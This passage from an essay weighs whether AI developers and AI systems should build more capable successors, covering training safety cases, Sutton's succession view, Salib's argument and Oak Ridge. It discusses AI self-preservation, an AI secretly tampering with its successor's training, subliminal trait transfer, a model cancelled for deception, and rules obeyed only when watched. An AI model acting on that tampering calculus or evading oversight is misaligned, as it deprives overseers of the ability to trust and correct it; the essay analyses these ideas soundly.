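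卜 describes the guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site. The argument must cover how the developer aligns, confines and monitors the model. Someone outside the group that wrote it then prepares a dissent, looking for flaws, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw in the argument triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument.

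The dissent could be very valuable if the dissenter thinks differently from the team. If the team catches 60% of bad machines and the dissenter catches half of the rest, *c* rises to 80%, and the check justifies a loss of up to 4 from delay instead of 3. If the dissenter shares the team's assumptions, *c* may hardly change.

In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used for the activity it covered. In September, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The cancellation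 shows that a check can stop a product from going on sale, but it concerned a finished model with faults that the tests could detect. A safety case for training has to deal with faults that have not yet appeared.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release. Because the company cannot yet rely on a model's good intentions during training, it confines the model to systems without live internet access. This is sensible when a model's purpose is unknown, because it limits what a bad model can do before anyone has identified it.

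The main weakness is that the company assesses its own argument. Zvi would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff, so that they aren't all held by one level of management. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that meeting all of them would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom co-led its safety case programme. They later wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute, but if they are right about the fear, the written dissents will leave out things that people inside the company already know.

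### Keep going

Others think slowing down would do more harm than going ahead. US President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). If a hostile state would build the machine anyway, a careful country that waits still faces the danger and loses its influence over how people use the machine.

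Other reasons to continue do not depend on a race. Every year of delay leaves diseases uncured. Developers also learn about faults by building systems that have them, as Amodei's remark about 2023 implies. New rules may also make matters worse. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that large companies can afford the lawyers to shape such rules and shut out newcomers.

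The argument from competition is strong when *p* is small, or when the rival's machine would be much more dangerous than one's own. It fails if the machine is likely to be bad whoever builds it, because the winner then suffers the loss along with everyone else. It also assumes that the lead is too small to allow a delay. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so a six-week delay would use up at least 12 to 23% of it. Zvi thinks the lead is larger in practice and that other measures could protect it, which would allow a longer pause.

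Le Pogam's objection deserves an answer, since a regulator is also hard to check, but it applies equally to leaving the decision to a few companies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that, despite what Anthropic's chief executive writes in his essays, the only federal bill the company had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

### Accept successors beyond our control

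Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, questions whether losing control should count as a loss. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for machines to succeed them instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government or shared view that could stop the process. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time.

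Sutton compares the machines to children. Parents do not know what their children will do with their lives, and they do not verify that the children's purposes match their own. They try to teach good values and then give up control, and most people would think it wrong to demand more. On this view, a builder who insists on controlling every later generation of machines wants something no generation of people has ever had.

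The first part of the argument is a prediction, and even a correct prediction would not make the outcome good. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to hasten their deaths. The comparison with children is better, but children inherit most of what their parents care about through shared biology and years of living together. A machine might inherit very little. If it killed people in pursuit of something no person would find valuable, few parents would recognise it as a child. Accepting a successor therefore still requires some knowledge of its purpose, though perhaps much less than controlling it would.

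### What developers ask of an AI builder

An AI system that helps build its successor may have to make a similar decision, and its developers have given it some guidance on how to do so. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to shape other models only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them. Claude should not push a model toward Claude's own views about what training should achieve, or toward preserving Claude's traits. If someone asks for training data that could produce a harmful model, Claude may go ahead, decline or ask for clarification, but may not secretly corrupt the data. It should judge its successors without special leniency, and give great weight to keeping its work and the models it helps build legible to people.

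OpenAI's Model Spec is more general. Under it, the assistant may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and must not treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering computing power as ends in themselves. It should also make its best effort at a task or say where it is falling short. An assistant that followed these rules while training another model would aim for what its instructions specified and not quietly do poor work because it disliked the result.

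Both companies thus prefer open refusal to sabotage. If the AI has misjudged the situation, people can overrule a refusal, give the work to someone else or learn from the objection, but they may never discover that the AI has corrupted a dataset. In its June article, Anthropic raised the possibility that future models would be wise enough to halt development if they could not make it safe. Under the constitution, they could do this only by declining to work on it and explaining why, and people could carry on without them.

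These rules guarantee little by themselves. A model that secretly pursued a different goal might follow them only while someone was watching. Even a completely faithful model could not avoid passing on a trait it does not know it has, as the teacher models in the subliminal learning experiments did through lists of numbers.

### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

The law professor Peter Salib argues that many AI systems would have their own reasons to refuse. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he applies people's fear of advanced AI to the AI itself:

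1. A much more capable agent with different goals is a threat to a less capable one.

2. Nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable agent will share its builder's goals, and an AI that could improve itself might not know either.

3. An AI with goals of its own would usually want to survive to pursue them.

4. It therefore has a reason not to create the improved version, just as people have a reason not to create the AI.

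If Salib is right, Good's intelligence explosion could stall because the machines able to start it would choose not to. The argument rightly treats the machine as a builder with the same problem as any other. An AI that could not verify its successor's purpose would be in no better position than the engineers with an alien message.

The argument could fail in several ways. The AI might not realise the danger, since a system can be good at writing training code before it is good at thinking about its own future. It might be able to improve itself without putting its goals at risk, for example with a faster subroutine that a Gödel machine can prove useful. Or it might fear that a rival AI would improve first, which would put it in the prisoner's dilemma too. Salib's third step also fails for an AI that does not mind being replaced, and both Anthropic and OpenAI try to train such models.

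The model also values not building at 0 because it assumes the builder then carries on as before, but an AI may not, since developers replace their AI systems regularly. An AI that expects to be retired within a year whatever it does has little to protect by refusing, and might prefer to help with its successor in the hope of influencing it. Suppose it values a future that shares its goals at 100 and any other future at 0. If people build the successor without its help, the chance of a future that shares its goals may be 5%. If it helps and secretly favours its own goals, the chance may be 40%. Helping is then worth 40 to the AI and refusing is worth 5, so it has a strong reason to take part.

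The fear that Salib describes could lead to tampering instead of restraint, which would be much worse for people. His argument is most convincing for an AI that decides whether a successor gets built. Current models don't make that decision, though they already do much of the work on the next generation when people ask them to.

### Oak Ridge

People have also built things without knowing what they were for. During the Second World War, thousands of young women worked at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They watched meters and turned dials on calutrons, machines that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb used in war. Supervisors taught them to keep the needles in the right range but did not tell them what the plant produced, and most found out only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

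The operators did their job well despite their ignorance. Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer who helped run the project, recalled a production contest between them and a group of scientists. The operators won because the scientists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

In other parts of the plant, secrecy was dangerous because the staff could not look for a safety fault until someone had told them part of the plant's purpose. The physicist Richard Feynman says in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that a colleague visited Oak Ridge and found staff handling uranium dissolved in water without knowing that it could start a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction needs much less uranium in water than in a bomb. Feynman insisted that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material worked. He then went to explain the danger, and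 engineers redesigned the plant.

If one of the operators had refused to work without an explanation, she would have lost her job and the plant would have hired someone else. When an AI builder refuses, every copy of the model makes the same decision at once, which could stop all the work that depends on it. A mistaken refusal by the model would therefore do far more damage than one by a single operator.

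### Options short of refusal

A builder who is unsure has options besides finishing the machine or walking away, and the easiest is to ask what the machine is for. If a developer wants training data that rewards persuasive answers, the builder can ask who the model is supposed to persuade. The developer may lie, but the answer leaves a record that others can later compare with what the developer did.

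The builder can also make only part of the machine. It might write the code that loads the data and measures the results, and leave the reward for someone to approve. The two scientists in *His Master's Voice* do this when they explore one dangerous effect before telling anyone about it. The method works if some part reveals the machine's purpose, but at Oak Ridge the army divided up the work to keep the purpose hidden.

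Clear records help whoever checks the work next. A builder can record why it chose each dataset, keep its failed attempts and report the obstacles it met, including those that GPT-6.2 tended to leave out. The records would show which model wrote any lists of numbers used as data, so people would know where else to look if that model turned out to have a fault, but they would not expose a preference hidden in the lists.

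Finally, the builder can keep the decision reversible by saving the old machine, limiting what the new one controls and setting a date for review. In the model, this reduces *L*. If it cut the loss from 100 to 20, building would be worthwhile at any *p* below 33%, instead of 9%. The builder would still know no more about the machine's purpose, and a mistake would be less harmful only while going back remained possible. Nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, and an organisation that has dismissed the people who did the work before may be unable to switch the new machine off.
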